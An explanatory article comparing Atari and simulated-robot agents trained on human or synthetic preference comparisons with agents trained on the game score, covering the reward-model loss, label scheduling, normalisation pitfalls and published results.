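# Learning from human preferences and learning from a score: how performance compares and what limits it

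## Two ways to tell an agent what to achieve

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numbers called rewards that rate the results, and changes its behaviour to collect higher rewards. The rewards can come from a score or be learned from a person's preferences. In the Atari game Breakout, for example, the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks and earns points for every brick destroyed. An agent can learn the game from these points. It can also learn without receiving them if a person watches pairs of clips of its play, each clip a second or two long, and marks the better one in each of a few thousand pairs. A neural network called the reward model learns to predict rewards that agree with the person's choices, and the agent trains on those predictions.

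A score-trained agent learns from the points, and a preference-trained agent learns from the comparisons. Preference training is for tasks that have no score, such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, two examples from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Breakout doesn't need it, since the game keeps its own score. But researchers can measure how much an agent loses by learning from comparisons only when a score exists, as it does in games and simulators.

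### Policy, reward and return

At every time step, the agent receives an observation and picks an action. In Breakout, the observation is the last few frames of the screen, and an action might be moving the paddle left. The rule that turns observations into actions is the agent's *policy*, now usually a neural network with many adjustable weights. The *reward* is the number the agent receives for a single step, and the *return* is the sum of rewards over a longer stretch, often one whole game. Training adjusts the weights to increase the average return. This is hard because rewards come late. In Breakout, the agent earns points when the ball reaches the wall, not when the paddle hits the ball, so the learning algorithm has to determine which earlier actions led to the points.

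Most algorithms also give near rewards more weight than distant ones. In the usual formula, given in *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (Daley and Amato, 2021), the agent maximises the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards of successive steps and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Christiano and colleagues set γ to 0.99 for Atari, so a reward 100 steps ahead (just under seven seconds of play) counts about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. To grade agents, researchers normally drop the discount and report average points per game.

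This procedure doesn't depend on where the reward comes from. An algorithm that learns from game points can also run on the output of a reward model, so researchers can keep the environment and algorithm the same and change only the source of the reward.

### Games and simulated robots with a known score

The Atari 2600 is a home console from 1977 with more than 500 games. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) connects an emulator of the console to a standard interface for learning programs. The agent receives the 160-by-210-pixel screen and responds with one of 18 joystick actions. The reward at each step is typically the change in score since the previous frame. The emulator runs at up to 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times the speed of the console, which matters because agents practise for tens of millions of steps.

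Scoring differs from game to game. The Farama Foundation's *Breakout* documentation explains that the player has five lives and that a brick's value depends on its colour. The score in Breakout never goes down. In Pong, a form of table tennis against a computer opponent, the player gains points when the ball passes the opponent's paddle and loses points when it passes the player's own, according to the Farama Foundation's *Pong* page. A weak Pong player therefore finishes with a negative score.

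The simulated robots run in MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact), a physics engine that computes how jointed bodies move and touch. In *Opening up a physics simulator for robotics*, Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues (2021) attribute its popularity among roboticists to its contact model, which captures the main features of touching objects and often runs much faster than real time. One standard robot, the Half Cheetah, is a two-dimensional runner. The agent receives 17 numbers that describe the positions and velocities of the body parts and sets the torque at six joints. In the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* specification, the reward is forward speed minus a small penalty for large torques, so a cheetah that thrashes about without moving forward gets a negative reward.

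Because such tasks come with an exact score, researchers can withhold it during training and use it for grading. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) says this lets researchers evaluate the method objectively and experiment faster with simulated judges. The score used for grading is called the *true reward*. It is "true" only in the sense that it is the benchmark's own standard, and it may not capture everything a person might want from the game.

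To withhold the score, Christiano and colleagues blacked out its display in all seven of their Atari games, along with the count of enemy ships in BeamRider, a shooting game, and the speedometer in Enduro, a car race. They also removed the signals that mark the loss of a life or the end of a game, since those carry information about the goal. In the robot tasks, they removed the penalty for large torques because a person watching a video cannot see torque. These changes make the comparison fairer, but they also alter the tasks slightly, so the scores are not exactly comparable with those from papers that used the standard versions.

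### Human labels and synthetic labels

Each recorded comparison is a label. *Human labels* come from people who watch the clips. The contractors who judged Atari clips for Christiano and colleagues first played the game for five minutes. Their instructions were to "select the one in which better things happen", which in Breakout meant hitting the ball, breaking blocks and keeping the ball from falling off the bottom of the screen. They could also declare a tie or click "can't tell".

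*Synthetic labels* come from a program that compares the true reward in two clips and picks the clip that earned more. When neither clip contains a point, which is fairly common in games where points are rare, the program records a tie. Some papers call this program an oracle or a scripted teacher. The score still influences the agent, but only through one label per pair of clips, which doesn't show how large the difference was.

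Synthetic labels test the method alone. If an agent does badly with them, Ibarz and colleagues reason, then either the reward model has failed to fit the labels or the agent has failed to maximise the reward model's output. With human labels, the person may also mark the wrong clip by mistake, or may want something other than what the game rewards. Comparing a human-label run with a synthetic-label run of the same size therefore gives an estimate of how much the person affects the result.

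The estimate is rough because Christiano and colleagues averaged three runs for each synthetic-label curve on Atari but had only one run with people, and their contractors worked at uneven rates. Luck and the timing of the labels may therefore account for part of any difference. A human judge can also help, since a person may favour useful progress that the score ignores.

Collecting human labels takes time, which pushes researchers towards synthetic ones. The contractors needed three to five seconds for an average comparison and between half an hour and five hours for an experiment. That is practical once, but not for a benchmark on which many laboratories want to test many variants repeatedly. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) therefore wrote simulated teachers with human-like flaws for *B-Pref*. One picks the wrong clip 10 per cent of the time, and another gives more weight to the end of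 a clip than to its beginning. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) also uses a scripted labeller, and alters 16 or 28 per cent of its labels to make it resemble real people more closely.

Randomly altering labels imitates slips of attention but not a person who consistently wants something other than points, so researchers still need people for that case. Some report results with both scripted and human labels. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives average scores of 78.6 with a scripted teacher and 75.5 with human teachers on a set of simulated robot tasks.

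### What counts as a ceiling

A performance ceiling is a level of true reward that a training method does not pass. Its mildest form is a shortfall at a fixed label budget. For example, a preference-trained agent might earn less than a score-trained one when it has only 700 labels. The two properties that Lee and colleagues' benchmark measures are performance under a fixed budget and robustness to flawed teachers. The shortfall may disappear at 1,400 labels, so a result at one budget is weak evidence of a lasting limit.

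A plateau is more serious, because neither more labels nor more training improves performance. To demonstrate one, researchers have to vary the number of labels. Ibarz and colleagues tested four schedules, from about 1,100 labels to 6,800. On Hero, a game that demands a lot of exploration, agents that learned from preferences alone gained nothing from the extra feedback.

True reward can also rise and then fall during training, even as the reward model's predictions keep rising. This is called over-optimisation, and Ibarz and colleagues observed it when they froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent on it. Distinguishing over-optimisation from a plateau, or from an agent that never learned much, requires the whole training curve, not just a measurement at the end.

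Some apparent limits on an agent's performance come from the game itself. Breakout ends when the player reaches 864 points, according to *Interpretable experiential learning based on state history and global feedback* (2026), so two agents that both get there have the same score even if they differ in skill. If an agent trained on the score gets stuck at the same place as one trained on human preferences, the preference comparisons are probably not the cause.

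### The agent, the player and the judge

Whether a given level of play is a shortfall depends on the yardstick, and the literature uses several.

A score-trained agent is the right baseline for measuring how much performance an agent loses by learning from comparisons, as long as both agents use the same algorithm and get the same amount of practice. It is not the best possible player, however. On Breakout, *Interpretable experiential learning based on state history and global feedback* lists an average of 168 points for the first deep Q-network (DQN), a score-trained agent from 2013, and between 837 and 864 for a successor from 2019. The score-trained agents of Christiano and colleagues also did not train on the exact score, because the standard Atari set-up clips every reward to the range from −1 to 1, which makes all bricks in Breakout worth the same.

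Human scores are much easier for an agent to beat in some games than in others. On Breakout, Daley and Amato list 31.8 points for the human reference, 401.2 for the 2015 version of DQN and 1.7 for random play. The human reference also differs between papers. For Pong, Daley and Amato list 9.3 points, while *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) uses 14.6. Bellemare and colleagues caution that people often play games without trying to maximise the score.

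The human judge does not need to play the game, only to recognise the better of two clips. The natural measure of a judge is how often that choice agrees with the true reward. Skilled players and skilled judges may be different people. Ibarz and colleagues took their demonstrations from an expert game tester, but contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning judged the clips.

Suppose a preference-trained agent averages 100 points on Breakout. That is about three times the human reference score, a quarter of DQN's 2015 score, and less than an eighth of the maximum. It would be accurate to call the agent superhuman or far behind the state of the art, but neither description would establish whether it plays better than its judges could recognise.

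### Normalised return, and where it misleads

A gap of 100 points means one thing in Breakout and another in a game with scores in the tens of thousands. To put tasks on a common scale, Lee and colleagues use a ratio:

normalised return = average true reward of the preference-trained agent ÷ average true reward of the score-trained agent

If a preference-trained cheetah averages 3,000 and a score-trained cheetah 4,000, the normalised return is 0.75. This ratio works well on tasks where an incompetent agent earns roughly zero and a competent one earns a lot. In Pong, however, an incompetent agent scores far below zero. A game runs to 21 points, so the final margin lies between −21 and 21, and Daley and Amato list −20.7 for random play and 18.9 for DQN. The table uses DQN as the score-trained agent. For each agent, it gives the plain ratio and the share of the gap between random play and DQN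 that the agent has closed. The agents in the three middle rows are invented.

| Average Pong score | Plain ratio | Share of the distance from random play to DQN |
|---|---|---|
| −20.7 (random play) | −1.10 | 0.00 |
| −10 | −0.53 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| 18.9 (DQN) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

An agent that wins as many points as it loses gets a normalised return of zero, as if it had learned nothing, although it has covered more than half the distance. The ratio is even more misleading when the score-trained agent is weak. If the score-trained agent averages −10 and the preference-trained agent −20, the ratio is 2, so the worse agent looks twice as good. If the score-trained agent averages 0.5 and the preference-trained agent 2, the ratio is 4, although they differ by only 1.5 points.

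The underlying problem is that the ratio depends on where zero falls on a game's scoring scale. Adding 21 to every Pong score would change no outcome, but it would raise the ratio for the agent at −10 from −0.53 to 0.28. Bellemare and colleagues had the same problem when they divided scores by those of a random agent. In Freeway, where random play scores close to zero, ordinary results of 10 to 20 points produced ratios in the thousands.

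Subtracting the random agent's score from both the numerator and the denominator fixes most of this, and the right-hand column of the table shows the results. Daley and Amato do the same subtraction but use a human player in place of the score-trained agent. By that measure, DQN reaches 132 per cent of human performance on Pong, or 112 per cent with the other human reference score, 14.6. Ibarz and colleagues also set random play to 0, but they set the best return among their own set-ups to 1, so an agent can reach 1 and still be far behind a score-trained agent.

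The corrected ratio still fails when the score-trained agent barely improves on random play, because the denominator is again close to zero. For such games, reporting the raw scores alongside a random agent's score is more reliable than reporting any ratio.

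## How comparisons become a reward and train an agent

A comparison only ranks two clips, but a reinforcement learning algorithm needs a number at every step. Christiano and colleagues get from one to the other with three processes that run at the same time:

1. The agent acts in the environment, the reward model predicts a reward for each step, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more of the predicted reward.
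2. A program cuts pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour and sends some of them to a judge, who picks the better clip in each pair.
3. A supervised learning algorithm adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the answers collected so far.

Both networks start with random weights, so the judge first compares clips of random behaviour. On Atari, the first 500 comparisons come from this stage. The reward model trains on them for 200 passes before the agent starts learning, because an agent that learns from an untrained reward model may get permanently stuck in a bad policy.

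The agent trains on far more behaviour than people judge. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. A person made these comparisons in less than an hour, while the agent accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. On Atari, 5,500 comparisons of two 25-step clips cover at most 275,000 of 50 million steps, so for more than 99 per cent of its steps the agent trains on predicted rewards for behaviour that nobody has judged.

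The predicted reward for a given step also changes during training as new labels arrive. Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient algorithms, which directly raise the probability of actions that turned out well, because these had worked with changing rewards in earlier studies. They kept settings known to work with ordinary rewards and adjusted only the bonus for varied behaviour on the robot tasks. If anything, keeping those settings favours the score-trained agent.

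### The Bradley-Terry formula and the loss

Nobody tells the reward model what any single step is worth. What it can be tested on is the judge's choice, so its rewards have to yield a prediction of that choice. The conversion follows a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons:

P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Here P(1 ≻ 2) is the predicted probability that the judge prefers clip 1 to clip 2. R₁ is the sum of the predicted rewards over the steps of clip 1, R₂ is the same sum for clip 2, and exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The probability depends only on the difference between the two totals. It is 0.5 when they are equal and approaches 1 as R₁ grows larger than R₂. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to predict who will win.

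Suppose the reward model gives clip 1 a total of 2 and clip 2 a total of 1. Then exp(2) is 7.389, exp(1) is 2.718, and the probability is 7.389 / 10.107 = 0.731.

People make mistakes even on easy pairs, and the formula leaves almost no room for that when the totals are far apart. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that the judge answers at random 10 per cent of the time. Half of the random answers land on clip 1, so the corrected probability is

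P′ = 0.9 × P + 0.05

which turns 0.731 into 0.708. Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of how badly predicted probabilities match actual outcomes:

loss = −Σ [ μ₁ ln P′(1 ≻ 2) + μ₂ ln P′(2 ≻ 1) ]

The sum Σ runs over all the stored comparisons, and ln is the natural logarithm. The values of μ₁ and μ₂ are 1 and 0 if the judge chose clip 1, 0 and 1 if the judge chose clip 2, and ½ and ½ for a tie. The data exclude pairs marked "can't tell". If the judge chose clip 1 in the example, the loss for that pair is −ln 0.708 = 0.345. The loss would be 0.788 for a tie and 1.231 for clip 2.

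The table shows what the 10 per cent allowance does as the gap between the totals grows.

| R₁ − R₂ | P | P′ | Loss if the judge picks clip 1 | Loss if the judge picks clip 2 | The same without the allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.708 | 0.345 | 1.231 | 1.313 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.907 | 0.097 | 2.379 | 3.049 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.950 | 0.051 | 2.995 | 10.000 |

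The allowance limits what any single answer can add to the loss to about 3. Without it, one mistake on an obvious pair could add as much as dozens of ordinary comparisons, and fitting that mistake would distort the reward model's other predictions.

A label applies to a whole clip, but the agent needs a reward for each step. The loss raises the predicted reward of every step in the preferred clip and lowers it for every step in the other, without identifying which step decided the comparison. These changes are larger when the model had given the label a lower probability. Over thousands of comparisons, events that appear equally often in preferred and rejected clips are raised about as much as they are lowered, so their predicted rewards end up near the middle. In Breakout, the moment when the ball hits a brick appears mostly in preferred clips, so its predicted reward rises.

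This works only if judges choose as though they were adding up what happens inside the clip. The instructions to the contractors encouraged this by having them ignore how many lives the agent had left or which level it had reached, and count a clip that began after the agent's death as average play. The formula also gives an event at the end of a clip the same weight as one at the beginning. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) still fits its reward models with the same formula and loss, but other researchers doubt that people judge this way. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) gives the example of two agents that are equally far from a goal on average, one approaching it and the other moving away. A person would prefer the first, but summed reward may not reflect the difference.

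### Why the rewards need rescaling

Comparisons can't determine the offset of the reward. Adding 5 to the predicted reward of every step, for example, raises both totals in a pair of 25-step clips by 125, which leaves their difference and every predicted probability unchanged. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that no amount of preference data can distinguish two reward functions that induce the same preferences.

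The scale of the rewards is less clear-cut. If the reward model doubles every reward in the worked example, the probability rises from 0.731 to 0.881, so the formula does distinguish the two versions. But the fitted scale reflects how consistently the judge chooses. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) writes the formula with a factor β in front of each total, which is large for a consistent judge and small for an erratic one. The data determine only β times the reward, so a steady judge with mild preferences can produce the same data as an erratic judge with strong ones. If an error-free program supplies synthetic labels, the data don't determine even this product, because once the reward model ranks the pairs correctly, scaling up all its rewards keeps improving the fit.

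Reinforcement learning algorithms are sensitive to the size of rewards, so researchers have to set that size. Christiano and colleagues shift the predicted rewards to an average of zero and rescale them to a standard deviation of 1 on the robot tasks and 0.05 on Atari. The Atari value let them keep the learning rate and exploration bonus they used with the real score. Ibarz and colleagues also use 0.05, which they found by trial, and repeat the rescaling every 100,000 steps.

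### Fitting a network to a few thousand labels

A few thousand comparisons are a small data set for a network that takes images as input. On Atari, the reward model takes the same input as the policy, four consecutive greyscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels, and can easily memorise which clips won without learning why they won. Christiano and colleagues hold back 37 per cent of the labels to test for this. The training program increases a penalty on large network weights if the loss on the held-back labels exceeds 1.5 times the training loss, and reduces the penalty if the ratio falls below 1.1. The team also uses dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

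They train an ensemble of three reward models, each on a different random resample of the labels. They normalise each model's output separately and then average the three, so that one model's odd prediction has less effect. Models trained on slightly different data tend to give similar predictions in familiar situations and different ones in unfamiliar situations, so differences between the predictions also indicate where the labels leave the reward uncertain.

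### Choosing the pairs and spacing the labels

Christiano and colleagues use that disagreement to choose which pairs of clips the judge compares. The program draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs, uses each reward model to predict which clip the judge will prefer, and keeps the pairs on which the predictions vary most. If the three models put the probability that the judge prefers clip 1 at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the judge's answer will correct at least one of them, whereas if all three put it at 0.9, the answer will probably change the models little.

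They call this rule a crude approximation, and on some tasks the agent performed worse with it than with random selection. Ibarz and colleagues found no improvement over random pairs and dropped the rule. Later evidence is mixed. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) reports that, of the selection rules in Lee and colleagues' benchmark, disagreement reliably produced the best policies. Those rules also include entropy, which favours pairs where the model's prediction is close to 50–50, and coverage, which spreads the chosen pairs across the available behaviour. In *LEMUR*, an entropy rule brought only a modest gain over random pairs.

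One weakness of entropy is that it is also high for two equally good clips, where the judge's answer is mostly noise. Information gain corrects for this by taking the uncertainty about the answer and subtracting the part that would remain even if the true reward function were known. Zhou and Biyik tested three rules with five ways of representing a reward model's uncertainty, and information gain was the only rule that matched or beat random selection with all five. They measured how well the models predicted unseen synthetic labels after just 60 queries, and the agents they later trained on the different models performed about equally well. Better questions can therefore save labels, but there is little evidence that they produce much better agents.

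Timing matters too. Early labels are valuable because the agent starts training on the reward model immediately, but the agent later reaches situations that no early clip contained. Christiano and colleagues therefore let the labelling rate fall without stopping it. After the first 500 labels on Atari, the rate is roughly proportional to

5,000,000 / (T + 5,000,000)

where T is the number of steps trained so far. The rate halves by step 5 million and is down to 9 per cent of its initial value by step 50 million. On this schedule, the first tenth of a 50-million-step run receives about 29 per cent of the remaining labels. The reward model also trains only on the latest 3,000 labels, which gives more weight to the agent's current behaviour. Collecting every label at the start did much worse, for reasons that belong with over-optimisation.

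### How long a clip should be

Christiano and colleagues showed their judges clips of robot movement lasting 1.5 seconds (15 to 60 steps, depending on the task) or clips of Atari play lasting about 1.7 seconds (25 steps). When they tried single-step clips in the robot tasks, the agents did markedly worse with the same number of labels. A still image of a cheetah in mid-stride gives little idea of whether it is running or falling.

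Longer clips were much more helpful per clip but much less helpful per frame. A 50-step clip improves the reward model more than a 25-step clip, but less than twice as much, because the judge still gives one answer and the model has to spread it over twice as many steps. With very short clips, people spent most of their judging time working out what they were looking at, so extra footage added little time. Beyond a certain length, judging time grew roughly in proportion to clip length. Christiano and colleagues aimed for the shortest clips for which this was true.

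Assmus and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with an algorithm that trains the policy directly on comparisons of clips, without a reward model. They derive an error bound for it that worsens when clips are too short or too long, and the results of a small experiment were consistent with the bound. The bound doesn't transfer directly to Christiano and colleagues' method, but it suggests that judges' patience isn't the only reason to compromise on clip length.

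### Hiding the end of the game

Many simulators end an episode when the agent fails, for example when a walking robot falls over, which reveals part of the goal. Suppose the reward model has learned nothing and predicts +1 for every step. The agent collects more reward by staying upright, so it learns to balance without any useful information from the judge. If the model predicts −1 for every step, the agent learns to fall as quickly as possible. The agent's behavior then depends on the reward's offset, which comparisons can't determine.

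The documentation of imitation, a software library for learning from demonstrations and preferences, warns that episodes of varying length can make results deeply misleading. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, and MountainCar, where it drives a car up a hill, a reward model only has to get the sign of the reward right. The documentation also cites an imitation algorithm that reached a third of expert performance without seeing an expert demonstration, because its built-in bias suited the task. By default, the library blocks preference training in environments whose episodes vary in length.

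Christiano and colleagues removed the clue in the robot tasks by replacing the early ending with a penalty for leaving the permitted range of positions, which the agent has to learn about from comparisons. In Atari, they removed it by hiding the ending from the agent. The game still restarts after the last life, but the agent experiences it as one continuous game. In every game except Pong, the program that supplies synthetic labels subtracts a penalty at each restart.

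Hiding the endings changes what good play means. Losing the last life normally ends the agent's chance to earn more points, but in the endless version the agent takes a fixed penalty and keeps playing. In Seaquest, the player commands a submarine that must surface for air, which takes time away from shooting. Ibarz and colleagues found that their agents never learned to surface, because the extra shooting was worth more than the small penalty for running out of air. A low Seaquest score is therefore partly a result of the modified task.

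### What Ibarz and colleagues changed

Random play rarely reaches the interesting parts of a hard game, so the judge has little to compare. Ibarz and colleagues addressed this with demonstrations, using three to nine recordings of the expert tester playing each game. The agent first learns to imitate these demonstrations, and the judge's first 500 comparisons use clips of the agent playing after this training. The reward model trains on those labels, and the agent then goes through the demonstrations again with the model's predicted rewards added. The main loop then alternates 500 times between 100,000 steps of play with the reward model fixed and a round of refitting it.

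They also replaced the policy-gradient algorithm with deep Q-learning from demonstrations. A Q-learning agent estimates each action's value, which is the discounted reward it can expect after taking that action, and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. An additional loss pushes the value of the expert's action above that of every alternative by a fixed margin. The agent learns repeatedly from a memory of up to a million past steps. The memory stores no rewards, since they would become outdated as the reward model changed. The current reward model computes them each time the agent revisits a step.

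Some of the runs with synthetic labels also generated labels from the demonstrations. A program paired each clip from the first comparisons with a random demonstration clip and recorded the demonstration as the winner, which turned the first 500 labels into 1,500. This assumes that the expert plays better than the newly trained agent, which the program did not check. The expert lost at Pong by an average of 8 points. In Breakout, the expert never used the strongest strategy, which is to tunnel through the wall and bounce the ball along behind it, and the automatic labels lowered the agent's scores there.

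Finally, Ibarz and colleagues used a single reward model instead of three, since the ensemble slowed refitting and its disagreement hadn't produced better queries. They kept the clip length, the 10 per cent allowance and the hidden game endings.

An agent that imitates an expert gets information that comparisons don't provide, so its scores can't show how well it would do with preferences alone. Ibarz and colleagues also ran their method without demonstrations, and those runs are the closest match to Christiano and colleagues' Atari experiments. But the two sets of agents used different learning algorithms, and their scores differ widely on several games.

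## The first comparisons on Atari games and simulated robots

Christiano and colleagues aimed for agents trained on preferences to do nearly as well as agents trained on the score, with much less feedback. They tested this on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. For each one, they plotted the true reward during training for agents that learned from the score, from synthetic labels and from human labels. Each human-label curve shows a single run, while the other curves average five runs on the robot tasks and three on the Atari games.

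### Eight robot tasks

Five of the robots have to move forward: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker, the four-legged Ant, the Half Cheetah and the Swimmer. An arm called the Reacher has to hold its tip close to a target. The last two tasks are to balance a single pendulum and a double pendulum on a cart.

People made 700 comparisons for each task, and a program made 350, 700 or 1,400. Each clip lasted 1.5 seconds, so 700 pairs contained 35 minutes of movement. With 700 comparisons, the preference-trained robots nearly matched the average performance of the score-trained ones on all eight tasks, but their training was less stable and their results varied more.

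With 1,400 synthetic labels, the preference-trained robots did slightly better than the score-trained ones. This is odd, because all the labels came from the score. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have provided some reward shaping. It learns to assign positive rewards to any behaviour that high reward usually follows, so the robot gets useful feedback earlier. They didn't test this explanation. The preference-trained robots also had a specially adjusted bonus for varied behaviour, so extra exploration could explain part of their advantage if the score-trained robots had a smaller bonus or none.

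Human labels were between half as efficient as synthetic ones and equally efficient, depending on the task, so 700 human comparisons were about as useful as 350 to 700 synthetic ones. On Ant, however, human labels did much better than synthetic ones, apparently because the instructions told judges to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

One of the paper's authors judged the clips of Reacher and Half Cheetah to save time, so two of the eight human-label runs don't test inexperienced judges. On Hopper, progress was irregular because one contractor strayed from the labelling schedule. Averaging several runs would have smoothed this out.

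The robot results are the best in the paper, but the rewards in these tasks are also easy to learn. The true reward is a polynomial of degree at most two in distances, positions and velocities, and the reward model receives such quantities directly instead of having to extract them from a picture. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler way of learning the reward would have been enough for these tasks alone.

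No benchmark supplies a score for backflips, so researchers at OpenAI spent two hours writing a reward function by hand. The robot trained on it learned to flip, but they found its movement much less elegant than that of the robot trained on less than an hour of human comparisons. That judgment is their own impression of two videos, and the people who made the comparisons were also members of the research team.

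### Seven Atari games

On Atari, people made 5,500 comparisons per game. The number of synthetic labels is less clear. Christiano and colleagues give it once as 350, 700 or 1,400, but they also discuss results for 3,300 labels, and Ibarz and colleagues later listed the scores under 3,300 and 5,500. The smaller numbers are the same as for the robots and are probably left over from the description of those experiments.

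Preference training did best on BeamRider and Pong, where agents trained with 3,300 synthetic labels matched or nearly matched agents trained on the game score. Ibarz and colleagues give their scores as about 10,000 on BeamRider and 20 on Pong, where the maximum is 21.

On Seaquest and Qbert, agents trained on synthetic labels learned more slowly than the score-trained agents but eventually got close to them. In Qbert, where the player hops around a pyramid of blocks to change their colour, these agents scored about 5,000 points with 3,300 labels and 13,000 with 5,500. The agent that learned from human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of Qbert can be confusing and hard to evaluate.

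On Space Invaders and Breakout, agents trained with synthetic labels never matched agents trained on the game's score, but they did learn. In Space Invaders, where the player shoots at rows of descending ships, they often cleared the first level. In Breakout they reached about 20 points, or 50 with enough labels, compared with about 2 for random play.

In Enduro, the agent trained on human labels beat the one trained on the score and performed comparably to DQN. A car that steers at random hardly ever overtakes another, so the policy-gradient algorithm rarely encountered the behaviour it needed to reinforce. Agents trained on synthetic labels had the same difficulty. The human labels helped because the judges favoured any progress towards passing another car. This is a real advantage of human judgment, but the result also reflects how weak the score-trained agent was.

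In most of the games, human labels did as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse. Often 5,500 human labels performed about as well as 3,300 synthetic ones. Christiano and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the shortfall: the judges made mistakes, different contractors labelled the same run inconsistently, or they worked at uneven rates, so that too many labels came from a narrow range of situations. Better scheduling might fix the last problem, but one run per game isn't enough to tell how much each contributed.

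Short summaries of these results can mislead. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) reported that the method "failed to work at all" on Qbert and Breakout, did better than standard reinforcement learning on Enduro, and performed comparably on the other games. The claim of failure fits the Qbert run with human labels, but the Qbert runs with synthetic labels came close to the score-trained agent. The claim is too harsh for Breakout, where the agents trained on synthetic labels earned at least ten times as many points as random play.

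### The same games with a different algorithm

Ibarz and colleagues kept six of the seven games and dropped Space Invaders, for which they had no demonstrations. They added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, three games in which exploration is difficult. Each agent trained for 50 million steps, or 200 million frames of the game. They ran every set-up three times with synthetic labels.

The table compares their Q-learning agents that had no demonstrations with the earlier policy-gradient agents. The last column gives results from *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) for a similar Q-learning agent trained on the score, also without demonstrations.

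| Game | Policy gradient, 3,300 labels | Policy gradient, 5,500 labels | Q-learning, 3,400 labels | Q-learning, 6,800 labels | Q-learning on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 | 5,401 |
| Breakout | 20 | 20 | 40 | 100 | 275 |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 | 1,400 | 1,600 | 2,200 |
| Pong | 20 | 20 | 19 | 19 | 17 |
| Qbert | 5,000 | 13,000 | 7,800 | 5,800 | 20,694 |
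| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 | 800 | 1,000 | 1,863 |

The choice of algorithm matters as much as the source of the reward. On BeamRider, policy-gradient agents that never received the score scored almost twice as many points as the Q-learning agent that trained on it. On Enduro, Q-learning agents scored 1,600 points and policy-gradient agents scored zero after training on the same kind of labels. Comparing a preference-trained agent that uses one algorithm with a score-trained agent that uses the other could therefore make learning from preferences look much worse or much better than learning from the score.

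When both kinds of agent used Q-learning, those trained on 6,800 labels earned 73 per cent of the score-trained agent's points on Enduro, 56 per cent on BeamRider, 54 per cent on Seaquest, 36 per cent on Breakout and 28 per cent on Qbert. On Pong they did slightly better. Doubling the number of labels helped on Breakout, but scores fell on BeamRider and Qbert, which could be chance because there were only three runs.

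On two of the added games, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents made no progress from preferences alone. The Q-learning agent that Hester and colleagues trained on the score also did poorly, averaging 0.1 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 154 on Private Eye, while a human expert averaged more than 33,000 and 72,000. The comparisons are not to blame, because both games give points so rarely that an agent exploring at random finds almost none, whichever kind of feedback it gets.

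### With demonstrations on both sides

Demonstrations made a large difference in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Qbert. On Qbert, agents with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels did better than agents with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. Even a fifth of the recordings, typically a single game, improved performance significantly. Demonstrations lowered performance on Enduro, where the expert drove rather badly. Demonstrations typically halved the human time that Ibarz and colleagues needed to reach a given level of performance.

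Agents trained on both demonstrations and preferences beat agents that only imitated the expert in every game except Private Eye. In six games, they did so even with the smallest number of labels.

Ibarz and colleagues tested human labels only in combination with demonstrations. Human labels did better than synthetic ones on BeamRider, about equally well in most games, and clearly worse on Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. On Qbert, the human-label agent did about as well as the synthetic-label agents, so the 2017 failure doesn't show that people can't teach the game from short clips. The demonstrations may have got the agent past the stage where the clips were hardest to judge.

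The next table compares preference training and score training when both start from the same demonstrations. The preference-trained agents had 6,800 synthetic labels plus the automatic labels from the demonstrations, and no human labels. The last column gives the expert's average.

| Game | Trained on preferences | Trained on the score | Ratio | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 4,100 | 5,170 | 0.79 | 16,204 |
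| Breakout | 85 | 310 | 0.27 | 38 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 | 0.62 | 641 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 | 0.33 | 71,023 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 | 0.65 | 33,220 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 | not meaningful | −8 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 | 1.22 | 72,415 |
| Qbert | 14,000 | 21,800 | 0.64 | 89,210 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 | 0.04 | 74,374 |

Preference-trained agents scored lower than score-trained agents in seven of the nine games, usually by a third or more. A ratio isn't meaningful for Pong because its scores can be negative, but the preference-trained agent scored 8 points higher there.

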